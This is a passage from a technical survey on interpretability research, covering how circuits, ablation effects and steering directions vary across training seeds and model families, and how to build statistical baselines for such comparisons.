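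At step 4,000, ablating these four heads reduced seed 42's accuracy from 84% to 15%, while ablating four others in the same layer had no effect. In seed 271, the method selected four heads in the last two layers, and ablating them reduced accuracy at step 2,000 from 53% to 27%. In the other four seeds, the selected heads were also in the last three layers.

Xu then ablated four first-layer heads in seed 271, chosen because they had the same numbers as the heads selected in seed 42. Accuracy fell to 25%, and Xu concludes that both seeds use these heads. But head numbers are arbitrary, so this was effectively an ablation of four random first-layer heads. The control ablated random heads from the last two layers, so it can't show whether any four first-layer heads would have done the same damage. The result does suggest that the method missed part of seed 271's circuit. The heads it selected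 in that seed had changes in participation ratio of only 9 to 11, no clearer than those of some heads it rejected.

The difference between layers is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how the heads are numbered. Late in training, removing all 32 heads in the last two layers of seed 42 lowered its accuracy from 99.5% to 94%. In seed 271, removing four heads in those layers halved its accuracy. On harder examples, with longer gaps and distracting words, seed 271 reached 66% accuracy and seed 42 only 33%. Seeds that score similarly on ordinary examples can therefore use circuits that generalise differently.

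### Predicting ablation effects in another seed

McCann tested how well the importance of components in one seed predicts their importance in another, using the five bracket models with the same frozen input and output matrices. McCann aligned each of seeds 1 to 4 with seed 0 by searching for the rotations, and the order of heads and neurons, that brought the weights closest together, then replaced the output of each of ten components with its average and correlated the resulting losses between the two models in each pair.

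| Pair of seeds | Divergence between outputs (KL) | Correlation of ablation effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.000053 | 0.69 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.000190 | 0.54 |
| 0 and 3 | 0.000026 | 0.63 |
| 0 and 4 | 0.000024 | 0.52 |

In all four pairs, the two seeds behaved almost identically. Three pairs were below the limit of 0.0001 that McCann had set in advance, and the fourth was slightly above it. Yet the ablation effects in seed 0 explained only 27% to 48% of the variance in the other seed's ablation effects. The pair with the most similar outputs had the lowest correlation between ablation effects.

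Some of this shortfall may come from the matching. The search compared weights rather than functions, and never brought the two seeds' weights close to equal. If it paired a head that counts nesting depth with one that does something else, the correlation would be low even if both seeds had the same circuit. Matching heads by their attention patterns before comparing ablations would test this. With only ten components, one or two large effects can also dominate each correlation.

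Redundancy can also lower the correlation, even when the matching is right. Suppose a model answers "invalid" whenever a signal exceeds 0.5. In one seed, a single head writes a signal of 2, while in another, two heads write 1 each. Ablating the single head changes the answer, but ablating one of the two heads leaves a signal of 1, so the answer stays the same. Single ablations would therefore make the heads look necessary only in the first seed, although both seeds use the same algorithm.

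In Xu's seed 42, ablating the four heads one at a time lowered performance by 1, 4, 7 and 25 percentage points, or 37 in total, while ablating them together lowered it by 69. Because single-head ablations can understate the heads' combined effect by this much, comparing whole groups of heads is fairer than comparing heads one by one.

### Where circuits are consistent

Other studies report much more agreement between models. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) traced circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Models do this with several types of attention head, including name-mover heads, which attend to the right name and copy it to the output.

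These types appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. Name-mover heads, for example, emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens. The heads doing a given job could change later in training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. The study varied training time and model size, not the seed. However, models of different widths can't start from the same weights, so the results are indirect evidence that the algorithm doesn't depend on a particular initialisation.

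Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared seeds using four runs of a two-layer model with 3 million parameters, 16 attention heads and no MLPs. They measured how small changes to each head's weights affect the prediction of a given token. If changes that raise the model's overall loss also tend to make that token less likely, the head supports the prediction. This gives 16 numbers for every token in its context, one per head.

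Wang and colleagues plotted tokens so that those with similar numbers were close together. Tokens of the same kind, such as word endings, digits, or words that repeat an earlier phrase, formed regions in similar places in all four seeds. The plots also developed similarly during training, although they note some differences between seeds.

These findings describe a different level of the model, so they are compatible with the unstable heads. Reordering every token's 16 numbers in the same way doesn't change the distances between tokens, so Wang and colleagues' plots would look the same if every job moved to a different head. Tigges and colleagues added up the strength of each type of behaviour across all the heads in a circuit, so a job could move from one head to another without changing the total. Bali and colleagues' score and McCann's correlations concern individual components, so both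 would fall if a job moved to another layer or split between two heads.

In Rivière and Trott's seeds, the same behaviour appears at the same time but in different layers, so refitting a direction in a new seed has to cover every layer.

Two models can also share an algorithm and still respond in opposite ways when a researcher removes the same type of head. Copy-suppression heads, for example, make already repeated words less likely. In GPT-2, they hurt performance on the name task by suppressing the correct name, but Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia they help by suppressing the wrong name.

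### Variation within a single model

Circuits can differ between seeds because the search for them is unreliable. Tigges and colleagues used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates how much the output would change if a connection between components (an edge) carried its value from a contrasting input. It uses gradients averaged over several steps between the two inputs to avoid running the model once per edge. The highest-scoring edges form the circuit.

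*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how much circuits vary when the model stays the same. It used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks, and compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges in either. Resampling the prompts 100 times gave an average index of 0.56, which means that two circuits of 20 edges would share about 14.

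Much of the instability comes from variation in the effects of individual edges. Méloux and colleagues also computed these effects exactly in GPT-2 small, without gradients, and found that an edge's effect typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With the faster version of the method, which uses a single gradient, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Because the method keeps only the top-scoring edges, small changes in score then lead to different circuits.

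The circuit found also depends on the settings used. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a task about ordering years, six of seven settings produced circuits that reproduced the model's answers about equally well, with errors of 19% to 20%. Yet one of these circuits shared only three edges with the most typical one, giving a Jaccard index of 0.086. Their difference in size explains part of this, since the index for circuits of 10 and 28 edges can't exceed 0.36.

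Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index averages at least 0.8 over resampled prompts. As with refitted directions, a comparison between training seeds needs this average within a single seed, because an index of 0.5 between two seeds' circuits may be no lower than the index between two circuits from one seed.

Control results also vary within a model. Xu tested whether certain heads in Pythia-1B are needed for induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence by copying what followed the first time. The intact model got 4% of the test examples right, and ablating the 11 heads that seemed most involved reduced this to 0%. As a control, Xu ablated a random set with the same number of heads in each layer, and accuracy rose to 36%.

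Eight further random sets averaged 8% and ranged from 0.65% to 28%. Xu could not find a consistent explanation for the large increases. All nine results come from the same trained model, so the spread reflects which heads were randomly selected, not differences in training. A researcher who used one random set for each of ten training seeds could easily mistake a spread like this for a difference between the seeds.

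Using several random sets per seed is safer than using one, even when the first result looks unremarkable, because a single set can't show how much others would vary. Xu considers one set adequate when its effect is small and in the expected direction, and recommends at least five otherwise. But if the first draw in Pythia-1B had given 4%, a researcher would have had no reason to expect that another could give 36%.

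## How to turn seed variation into a statistical baseline

A seed baseline is the spread of a measurement over models that differ only in training seed. If a direction's effect in a new model lies far outside that spread, the new model probably differs from the others in more than its seed. But a handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of the spread, so a researcher also has to decide how far outside it an effect must lie to count as evidence of such a difference.

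*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had been comparing fine-tuning recipes without a baseline for seed variation, as if rerunning a recipe would give the same score. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the choice of questions alone gives a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points, but reruns that differed only in their seed varied about twice as much.

The usual measure of spread across runs is the standard deviation, $\sigma$. For a single language, *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) counts a difference between two runs as larger than seed variation if it exceeds $\sigma$. This is a low threshold because the difference between two runs of the same procedure has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\sigma$ and, if scores are normally distributed, exceeds $\sigma$ 48% of the time. For its main comparisons, the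 study requires a difference of about $2.8\sigma$, or twice that standard deviation, which two such runs exceed about 5% of the time.

Both thresholds assume $\sigma$ is known. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for $\sigma$ extends from 0.69 to 1.83 times the estimate with ten runs, and from 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate with three. The tokenizer study combines reruns of five tokenizers to get a more precise estimate, which works if the spread is similar for all five.

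### Ten runs, 45 pairs

Many measurements in earlier sections, such as circuit overlap, compare two runs. Ten runs give $10 \times 9/2 = 45$ pairs, but these aren't independent observations. *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations* (2021) uses trade between countries to illustrate the problem. US trade with the UK and US trade with France both depend on the US, so they tend to rise and fall together. Similarly, one unusual training run affects all nine pairs that include it.

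Suppose each pair's score is $d_{st} = \mu + a_s + a_t$, where $a_s$ is the contribution of run $s$ and has variance $\sigma_a^2$. Each run appears in nine of the 45 pairs, so the average score has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{4\sigma_a^2}{10} = 0.40\,\sigma_a^2 .$$

Treating the pairs as independent would give a variance of $2\sigma_a^2/45 = 0.044\,\sigma_a^2$, which is one ninth of the correct value, and would make the error bars one third of the correct length. The problem is milder if most of the variation is specific to each pair.

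*Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (2013) develops variance formulas that allow for pairs that share a member. Another option is to resample whole runs and recompute the pairwise comparisons. A resample can contain the same run twice, and pairs of a run with its own copy should be left out. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2021) leaves out such pairs when resampling the stimuli in brain recordings.

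### The Multi-Bootstrap

A measured effect also depends on the test prompts. Sellam and colleagues released the Multi-Bootstrap with the MultiBERTs to account for seeds and test examples together. For the effect of a direction, it works like this:

1. Put the effects in a table with one row per prompt and one column per training seed. If there are several measurements for a seed, average them first.
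2. Draw columns at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original table. With seeds A, B and C, for example, the draw might be A, A, C.
3. Draw rows in the same way.
4. Average the effects where the drawn rows and columns cross.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a thousand times.

The middle 95% of the thousand averages is a confidence interval for the average effect. The share of averages below zero is a p-value for the hypothesis that the true average is zero or less.

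In a *paired* design, every seed has a result both with and without the intervention. The researcher uses the same drawn rows and columns for both conditions and records the difference, which removes variation that affects both equally. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), which studies economic simulations, gives a formula for the gain. If the two conditions have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$ across seeds, $r$ paired runs estimate the difference as precisely as $r/(1-\rho)$ unpaired ones. At $\rho = 0.8$, ten paired runs are as precise as fifty unpaired ones.

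An *unpaired* design compares two separately trained groups, so it uses the same drawn prompts for both but draws each group's seeds separately. Runs of two architectures with seed number 3 aren't a pair, because the same number produces different weights in networks of different shapes. Sellam and colleagues also describe a design for comparing many runs with one existing model. It treats that model's score as fixed, so it can't measure how much the score would vary if the model were retrained.

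In the paired design, the fall in gender bias after extra training on text with swapped pronouns had a p-value of 0.001. Sellam and colleagues then used the unpaired design to compare the models that had this extra training with 25 new ones trained on such text from the beginning. The new models had an average bias score of 0.192, compared with 0.256:

| What the bootstrap resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
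| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations in the test only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Resampling only the seeds would have made the difference look convincing, but only for those 60 occupations.

The Multi-Bootstrap can also be too cautious. With $S$ seeds and $X$ prompts, the variance of the average effect is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{X} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{both}}}{SX},$$

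where the last term covers noise and prompts that affect some seeds more than others. Schütt and colleagues show that resampling both factors counts this last term about three times. If $V_S$, $V_X$ and $V_{SX}$ are the bootstrap variances from resampling seeds, prompts and both, their correction is $2(V_S + V_X) - V_{SX}$. Converting the three p-values above into rough standard errors suggests that the corrected p-value would be about 0.06 rather than 0.13.

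Owen and Eckles (2011), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, note that no exact bootstrap exists for crossed data, such as a table of seeds by prompts. They consider mild overestimation of the variance acceptable because the simpler alternative, resampling individual cells, is much worse. With ten seeds and 1,000 prompts, resampling cells would divide the seed variance by 10,000 instead of by 10.

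With few seeds, bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow. A standard 95% interval should miss the true average on a given side 2.5% of the time. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, calculates that the rate is 4.8% with ten observations and 7.7% with five, even for normally distributed data. Sellam and colleagues' proof that the Multi-Bootstrap works assumes large numbers of both seeds and examples.

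The MultiBERTs paper tests whether doubling BERT's training improves its MNLI accuracy, using the five seeds with checkpoints at both lengths, and reports p < 0.001. If all five seeds improve, however, no resample of the seeds can show an average decline. An exact sign test gives a 1 in 32 chance, or about 0.03, that all five differences would be positive if each were equally likely to have either sign. The smaller p-value therefore depends on an approximation that is poor with five seeds.

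### How much k runs can prove about an outside model

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, derive a limit that doesn't depend on any such approximation. Suppose we have $k$ runs and one outside model, and we measure the distance between each pair. The limit bounds how often the outside model would be farther from every run than any two runs are from each other, if it were just another run.

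A model is the odd one out if each of its distances to the other models is larger than every distance between two other models. At most one model can be the odd one out. If $a$ and $c$ both were, then for any third model $g$, the distance from $a$ to $g$ would have to be larger than the distance from $c$ to $g$, because $a$ is the odd one out, and also smaller, because $c$ is, which is impossible.

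If the outside model is just another run, all $k+1$ models have the same chance of being the odd one out. At most one can be, so these chances add up to at most 1, and

$$P(\text{the outside model is the odd one out}) \le \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

With ten seeds, the best bound this method can give is $p \le 1/11 \approx 0.09$, and reaching 0.05 takes 19 seeds. The 45 pairs among the ten seeds don't improve the bound, because it depends on the number of models. If the researcher looks at the outside model's distance to only one run, chosen in advance, the bound for $k$ seeds is slightly weaker, at $1/k$.

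A very large distance doesn't lower the bound either. If exactly one run in any set of eleven fails and ends up perhaps 100 standard deviations from the rest, the chance that it's the one we labelled "outside" is still 1 in 11. Ten similar runs can't rule out such failures. Getting a tiny p-value from a z-score of 100 requires an assumption about how rare extreme runs are, and the two failed Pythia-410M seeds show that assuming normality is risky.

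The bound requires the models to be *exchangeable*, meaning that if the outside model doesn't differ from the others, swapping the models' labels doesn't change the probability of any set of results. The distances can depend on one another in any way, but the researcher has to treat every model alike. Choosing prompts because they separate the outside model from the others would break this condition, as would excluding failed runs from the baseline without applying the same rule to the outside model.

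### Comparing two groups of seeds

Several seeds on both sides give much stronger evidence. Suppose each model has one score, such as the effect of its own number direction, and every score in one group of four is higher than every score in the other. If the groups don't really differ, all 70 ways of dividing the eight scores into two labelled groups of four are equally likely. Only two of them separate the scores completely, so the probability is at most 2/70, or about 0.03. For groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ runs, Chen and colleagues give the general bound

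$$\frac{2\,n_1!\,n_2!}{(n_1+n_2)!}.$$

| Comparison | Smallest bound |
|---|---|
| One outside model and 4 runs | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| One outside model and 10 runs | 1/11 ≈ 0.09 |
| One outside model and 19 runs | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| One outside model and 25 runs, as in the MultiBERTs | 1/26 ≈ 0.04 |
| 3 runs and 3 runs | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| 4 runs and 4 runs | 2/70 ≈ 0.03 |
| 10 runs and 10 runs | 2/184,756 ≈ 0.00001 |

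*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares two methods of training a 0.5-billion-parameter model, with three seeds each. On all four measures, the worst seed of one method beat the best seed of the other, and the group averages were 7 to 12 standard deviations apart. All nine pairs of seeds across the methods therefore agree, but they come from only six runs, so the bound for any one measure is 0.10. The result is more convincing than that bound suggests, assuming training rarely produces extreme runs.

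When the ranges overlap, a permutation test applies the same idea by counting how many ways of dividing the scores give a difference in averages at least as large as the observed one. Using it instead of a standard t-test matters most when the data are skewed and the groups differ in size. In one of Hesterberg's examples, comparing 23 telephone repair times with 1,664 others, the t-test gave p = 0.0045 and the permutation test gave p = 0.0171.

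### Fine-tuning runs of Qwen3-1.7B

Chen and colleagues applied these bounds to a common kind of claim, that fine-tuning changed something inside a model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to call software functions using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. The training used 900 examples and 29 steps. Each of the four runs had a different seed and trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights.

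To compare two models, the researchers ran both on 500 texts and recorded which pairs of SAE features, one at layer 14 and one at layer 22, were active together. They kept the 10,000 strongest of these links for each model. The distance between two models is 1 minus the Jaccard index of their two sets of links.

The four runs were 0.034–0.038 apart, and their distances from the base model were 0.057–0.061. A study with one fine-tuned model would have attributed the whole distance from the base to fine-tuning, although a new seed alone gives a distance more than half as large. They also ran direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers:

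| Training | Distance between runs | Distance from the base | Runs outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 4 runs | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 4 of 4 |
| SFT, 20 runs | 0.0298–0.0390 | 0.0571–0.0635 | 20 of 20 |
| DPO, 12 steps, 4 runs | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps, 4 runs | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps, 4 runs | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |

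A run is outside the band if it is farther from the base than any two runs are from each other. For SFT, the original run's z-score was −17.8 on the similarity scale, but four runs can't give a bound below 1/5. Chen and colleagues later increased the number of runs to 20, and all 20 were outside the band, which lowers the bound to 1/21, just under 0.05. The band also became wider, because more runs produce more extreme pairs.

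DPO was at the edge of its band at every length of training. An earlier analysis had given counts of 0, 2 and 4 out of 4, which looked like an effect that grew with training. Chen and colleagues withdrew that interpretation after finding they had processed the base model on a different type of GPU from the DPO runs. Reprocessing the same base model on another GPU changed its links by 0.037, about as much as changing the training seed did.

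Comparing SFT and DPO directly doesn't require a band. After 29 steps each, their distances from the base don't overlap, so the bound is 1/35. Chen and colleagues hadn't planned this calculation. The two methods also used different learning rates, so the result concerns the two recipes as a whole.

Exchangeability is harder to justify for the base model, because every run started from it. Suppose each run replaces 100 links at random. Two runs then differ by about 200 replacements, but each differs from the base by only 100, so the base should be well inside the band. If all the runs also make the same 100 further replacements, each run's distance from the base rises to 200, equal to the distance between runs. A real change that all the runs share could therefore leave the base at the edge of the band, as with DPO.

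But processing noise could produce the same pattern. Noise that affects every model's links, including the base model's, would make the distances about equal even if training changed nothing. The DPO result therefore neither establishes nor rules out a shared change.

The distances also provide little evidence about causes. When Chen and colleagues corrupted the features whose links were unique to the SFT model, its output changed 12 times as much on average as when they corrupted random features. But at two of the three link cutoffs tested, the effect of these features relative to that of features unique to the base model was smaller in the SFT model than in the base model. The baseline score for a causal direction should be the effect of an intervention.

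### Fine-tuning again or pretraining again

The Qwen runs share all of their pretraining, so their spread shows how repeatable the fine-tuning is, not what would happen with a freshly pretrained Qwen. Fine-tuned copies also share most of their coordinates, which is why one SAE could be used for all of them. The same distance measure would give large values between separately pretrained models simply because their coordinates differ.

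The MultiBERTs can be used to compare the two kinds of baseline. Fine-tuned models that came from different pretraining seeds agreed less on MNLI than models that shared one, and Sellam and colleagues found the same pattern in the other nine test sets or subsets they compared.

The difference is much larger for gender bias. The variances estimated earlier for Winogender give standard deviations of about 0.11 across pretraining seeds and 0.02 across classifier training runs. Suppose two separately pretrained models differ by 0.10. This looks like a clear effect when compared with differences between classifier reruns, which have a standard deviation of about 0.03, but it is unremarkable when compared with differences between pretraining seeds, which have a standard deviation of about 0.16.

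The runs in a baseline should therefore vary everything that the claim is meant to generalise over. Even within fine-tuning, the baseline depends on the recipe. When Chen and colleagues trained all of Qwen's weights instead of an adapter, the runs were 0.095–0.126 apart, about three times as far apart as with the adapter. Their original DPO runs all used the same data order. When they shuffled the data separately for each run, the standard deviation rose from 0.0012 to 0.0019, and none of the four runs was outside the band.

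Repeating a run with the same seed can also give a different model. Chen and colleagues ran DPO training twice with the same seed on the same machine. The losses matched for five steps and then diverged, probably because of rounding in parallel computations.

### Reporting an effect whose size or sign varies

Suppose a researcher refits a direction in ten seeds and measures how much it raises the log-odds of the intended answer. These invented results have an average of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.40:

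0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, −0.2, −0.5

The 95% confidence interval for the average is 0.01 to 0.59, so a report that gave only this interval would suggest a reliable positive effect. But someone who trains an eleventh model wants to know what to expect in that model. If the effects are normally distributed, the interval for a new seed is

$$\bar y \pm t\,s\sqrt{1 + \tfrac1k} = 0.30 \pm 2.26 \times 0.40 \times \sqrt{1.1},$$

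which is −0.65 to 1.25. The effect is probably positive on average, but it could easily be negative in the next model. More seeds would narrow the first interval towards zero width, while the second would still reflect the real variation between models.

A report on such an effect should include:

- the effect in every seed, with its own margin of error from prompts and refitting;
- the standard deviation and range across seeds, labelled so that readers don't mistake the standard deviation for the error of the average;
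- the number of seeds with a positive effect, a negative effect and an effect too close to zero to tell;
- the number of independent runs, and which runs the researcher excluded and why.

The third item matters because a seed with an effect of −0.2 and a margin of error of 0.3 isn't good evidence of a reversal. In the example, eight of ten effects are positive. Even if all ten signs are certain, the 95% confidence interval for the share of seeds with a positive effect is 44% to 97%.

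Finding a positive effect in all ten seeds tested would be strong evidence that most seeds have a positive effect, but not that all do. If 26% of seeds had a negative effect, a sample of ten would still be all positive about 5% of the time. A sample of 25 would be all positive about 5% of the time if 11% of seeds had a negative effect.

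## Testing claims that directions generalise across model families

Variation between training seeds provides a baseline for comparing directions across model families. To show that two families differ, researchers need to find a larger gap between them than between seeds of one family. They can test whether the families share a direction by transferring it from one to the other. The transferred direction has to outperform random directions and directions for unrelated concepts, and it should work nearly as well as one transferred between seeds by the same method. Transfer between seeds is the practical ceiling because two runs of one recipe are about as alike as separately trained models get.

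### How the ceiling changes the meaning of a result

Suppose a sentiment direction from family A has a normalised transfer of 0.45 in a model from family B, meaning it has 45% of the effect of that model's own sentiment direction after subtracting the effect of random directions. To find the ceiling for this score, the researcher maps sentiment directions from other seeds of B into the same B model, using the same kind of map fitted on the same amount of text.

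If the other seeds reach 0.62–0.81, the cross-family score of 0.45 suggests that the two families share part of the direction, but less than two runs of one family do. If the seeds reach only 0.40–0.50, this method can't detect any loss from changing the family, and the missing 55% comes from the map or from differences that any new run would show. Without the seeds, a reader would probably describe 0.45 as partial sharing in both cases.

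The interpretation of the 0.45 also depends on the floor, which is the score of an unrelated direction carried over by the same map. If a carried direction for formality scores 0.05 on the same sentiment measure, most of the 0.45 is specific to sentiment. If it scores 0.40, the map is probably turning every vector towards directions that disturb B's sentiment, and even a score that matched the ceiling would be little evidence that the sentiment direction generalises.

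A bad map between models makes seeds look further apart, which makes it harder to show that families differ. It also makes it easier to claim that families share directions, because when nothing transfers well, transfer between families looks no worse than transfer between seeds. A claim of sharing therefore needs the ceiling, which is the transfer between seeds, to be well above the floor.

Random controls can be more reliable in one model family than in another. When Xu ablated nine random sets of attention heads in OLMo-1B, the results differed by only about one percentage point. In Pythia-1B, the results of the same control ranged from under 1% to 36%. The number of random draws that is enough for one family may therefore be too few for another.

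### Vectors carried between families

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, report that linear maps transfer steering vectors between the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with almost no loss. They tested eleven concepts, including corrigibility, refusal and happiness. They fitted each map by ordinary least squares, and in the main experiment they fitted it on the same texts that define the steering vector.

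That choice nearly guarantees success. The concepts have 128 to 1,000 pairs of contrasting texts, which gives at most 2,000 activations, while each activation has 3,584 or 4,096 entries. With fewer texts than dimensions, least squares can normally fit every text exactly. If the rows of $X_A$ and $X_B$ are the two models' activations, then $X_A M = X_B$. A difference-of-means vector is a weighted sum of these rows, $v = c^\top X$, with positive weights for texts that have the concept and negative ones for texts that lack it. So

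$$v_A M = c^\top X_A M = c^\top X_B = v_B .$$

The carried vector is the receiving model's own vector, and it would be the same if random numbers replaced the source model's activations. The scores fit this explanation. On corrigibility, Llama-2 gave the target answers a probability of 91.20% with its own vector, 91.36% with the vector carried from Qwen2 and 91.41% with the one carried from Llama-3.1.

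For harmfulness, fairness, happiness and fear, Huang and colleagues used the main axis of variation among the differences instead of their mean. The mapped vector is then a weighted sum of the receiving model's own differences, but not an exact copy of that model's vector. This probably explains why a harmfulness vector from Qwen2-0.5B made at most 54% of that model's answers harmful but, after mapping, made 88% of Qwen2-7B's answers harmful, the same rate as Qwen2-7B's own vector.

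Their controls were a random matrix in place of the map and, between the two Llama models, no map at all. Steering mostly failed in both cases. But a random matrix isn't fitted to the receiving model's activations, so its failure can't show whether the fitted map needed anything from the source. Fitting the map on texts about a different concept is a fairer test, and Huang and colleagues did this too. These are the percentages of harmful answers:

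| Source and receiving model | No steering | Receiver's own vector | Map fitted on the same concept | Map fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Llama-2 | 0 | 96 | 96 | 94 |
| Llama-3.1 to Llama-2 | 0 | 96 | 96 | 36 |
| Llama-2 to Qwen2 | 0 | 88 | 90 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1 to Qwen2 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 32 |
| Llama-2 to Llama-3.1 | 4 | 100 | 96 | 38 |
| Qwen2 to Llama-3.1 | 4 | 100 | 98 | 64 |

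With the fairer map, the carried vectors had 35% to 98% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector, so some transfer between families seems real. On the seven concepts with two-choice questions, carried vectors raised the probability of the intended answer in 38 of 42 cases, but they raised the graded scores of open-ended answers in only 26 of 42.

Huang and colleagues report no baseline for transfer between seeds, so we can't tell why most of the harmfulness results fell so far. If someone pretrained Llama-2 again with another seed, a vector transferred between the two versions might also keep only 40% of its effect, because a few hundred texts are too few to fit such a large map. If it kept 95%, that would point to a difference between families. Huang and colleagues also set the steering strength by hand, from 1.5 to 20 for harmfulness, so the six results were not measured at equal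 levels of side effects.

Sadeghi and Becker avoided the overfitted map by using neutral text, and they decided before the experiment what would count as sharing. A direction carried over from another model counted as strongly shared if it had at least 80% of the effect of the target model's own direction, and as weakly shared if it had less than 50%. By these rules, nine of their twelve comparisons were inconclusive. They describe the thresholds as round values rather than estimates. Measuring how well directions carry over between seeds of the same model would provide estimates. If a direction carried between two seeds had only 60% of the effect of the target's own, we could not reasonably expect one carried between model families to reach 80%.

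They also found that probes kept more of their performance than steering vectors did in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and concluded that these models are more alike in how a concept can be read from them than in how it can be changed. Two training seeds of the same model might show the same gap, which would make it a general property of probes and steering vectors, unrelated to model family.

A seed baseline matters less when directions already transfer fully between families. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, directions that Murphy and Brostow rotated from one family to another raised the log-probability of the intended word by 17.6 nats in late layers, compared with 17.3 for the receiving model's own directions. Directions from another seed could hardly do better. A seed baseline matters more for the side effects on other words, which had a rank correlation of only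 about 0.45 between families when each model used its own direction for a word. We would need the same figure for two seeds of one model to know whether the low correlation reflects a difference between families.

The choice of words may have helped the transfer. Murphy and Brostow used only words that are single tokens in all five families' tokenizers, which left 13,369 of the 40,000 most frequent English words. Fehlauer and colleagues found that Pythia models trained from different seeds agree best on frequent words, so a baseline comparing seeds should use the same word list.

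### Features and directions carried between sizes

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, studied pairs of models of different sizes from the same family. They trained two affine maps together, one from the small model to the large one and one back, and penalised them for failing to undo each other. They then used the maps to stitch the two models together. With the small model first, the next-token losses were:

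| Pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small model into large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |

None of Chen and colleagues' three stitched models did better than the small model alone, and the Gemma combination's loss was 0.92 higher than the 9B model's, or about 2.5 times the perplexity. They still describe the stitched models' performance as close to the originals'. They did not stitch two seeds of the same size, which would show how much of the increase in loss comes from the change in size. The PolyPythias make this possible at 70M and 160M parameters.

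The steering test used vectors that make Gemma answer in a particular European language, built from 100 pairs of translated sentences per language. On 163 prompts that didn't ask for that language, vectors transferred between models worked well on average. Results for individual languages fell into two groups, with some vectors working about as well as the receiving model's own and others almost useless. Vectors for common languages tended to transfer better.

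A vector for a rare language might fail to transfer even between two seeds of the 2B model, either because each run learned the language less reliably or because the text used to fit the map contained little of it. Failure between the 2B and 9B models is therefore not enough to show that they represent rare languages differently. The steering experiments compare the transferred vector only with no steering and with the receiving model's own vector. Transferring a Danish vector and counting answers in Swedish would test whether the effect is specific to Danish.

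Chen and colleagues ran a broader test, checking each SAE feature on sentences with the same structure but different content. Features that fired on every version transferred more consistently than those that depended on the content. The pattern was somewhat similar when an SAE was retrained on GPT-2, where features for grammatical constructions recurred more often than features for spellings. Some of the difference in transfer might therefore appear even without a change in model size.

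*VERS* (2026) tests a much larger jump in size. It maps a direction from Qwen3-1.7B into models with up to 235 billion parameters. At every size tested, the direction shortened the models' reasoning and reduced the number of paragraphs that express doubt. The mapping was less successful with whole activations. After mapping, reconstructions of the larger models' activations explained 33–39% of the variance, compared with 63% for the source model. The steering strength was tuned separately for each model, so the results show that the direction works at some strength in each model, but not that its effect is equally strong at every size.

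### Models with a common ancestor

A direction can also transfer because one model is a modified copy of the other. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. They froze all the model's weights and trained one vector per layer, then moved the vectors to related models without any map. In this table, 1 is the gain from the receiving model's own vectors and 0 is no gain:

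| Receiving model | From the base model | From the instruction-tuned model | From the maths model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | 1 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruction-tuned | 0.94 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B maths | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 1 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruction-tuned | 0.55 | 1 | −0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B maths | 0.32 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 1 | 0.28 | – |
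| Llama-3.1-8B instruction-tuned | 0.74 | 1 | – |

The 14 transfers from Sinii and colleagues average 0.37, and 13 of them are positive. But the instruction-tuned and maths versions started from the base model's pretrained weights, so they inherited its coordinates. Between Pythia seeds, which share no pretrained weights, McCann's vectors failed when transferred without a rotation. The results from Sinii and colleagues are therefore good evidence that further training often preserves useful directions, but not that two models trained from scratch would develop the same ones.

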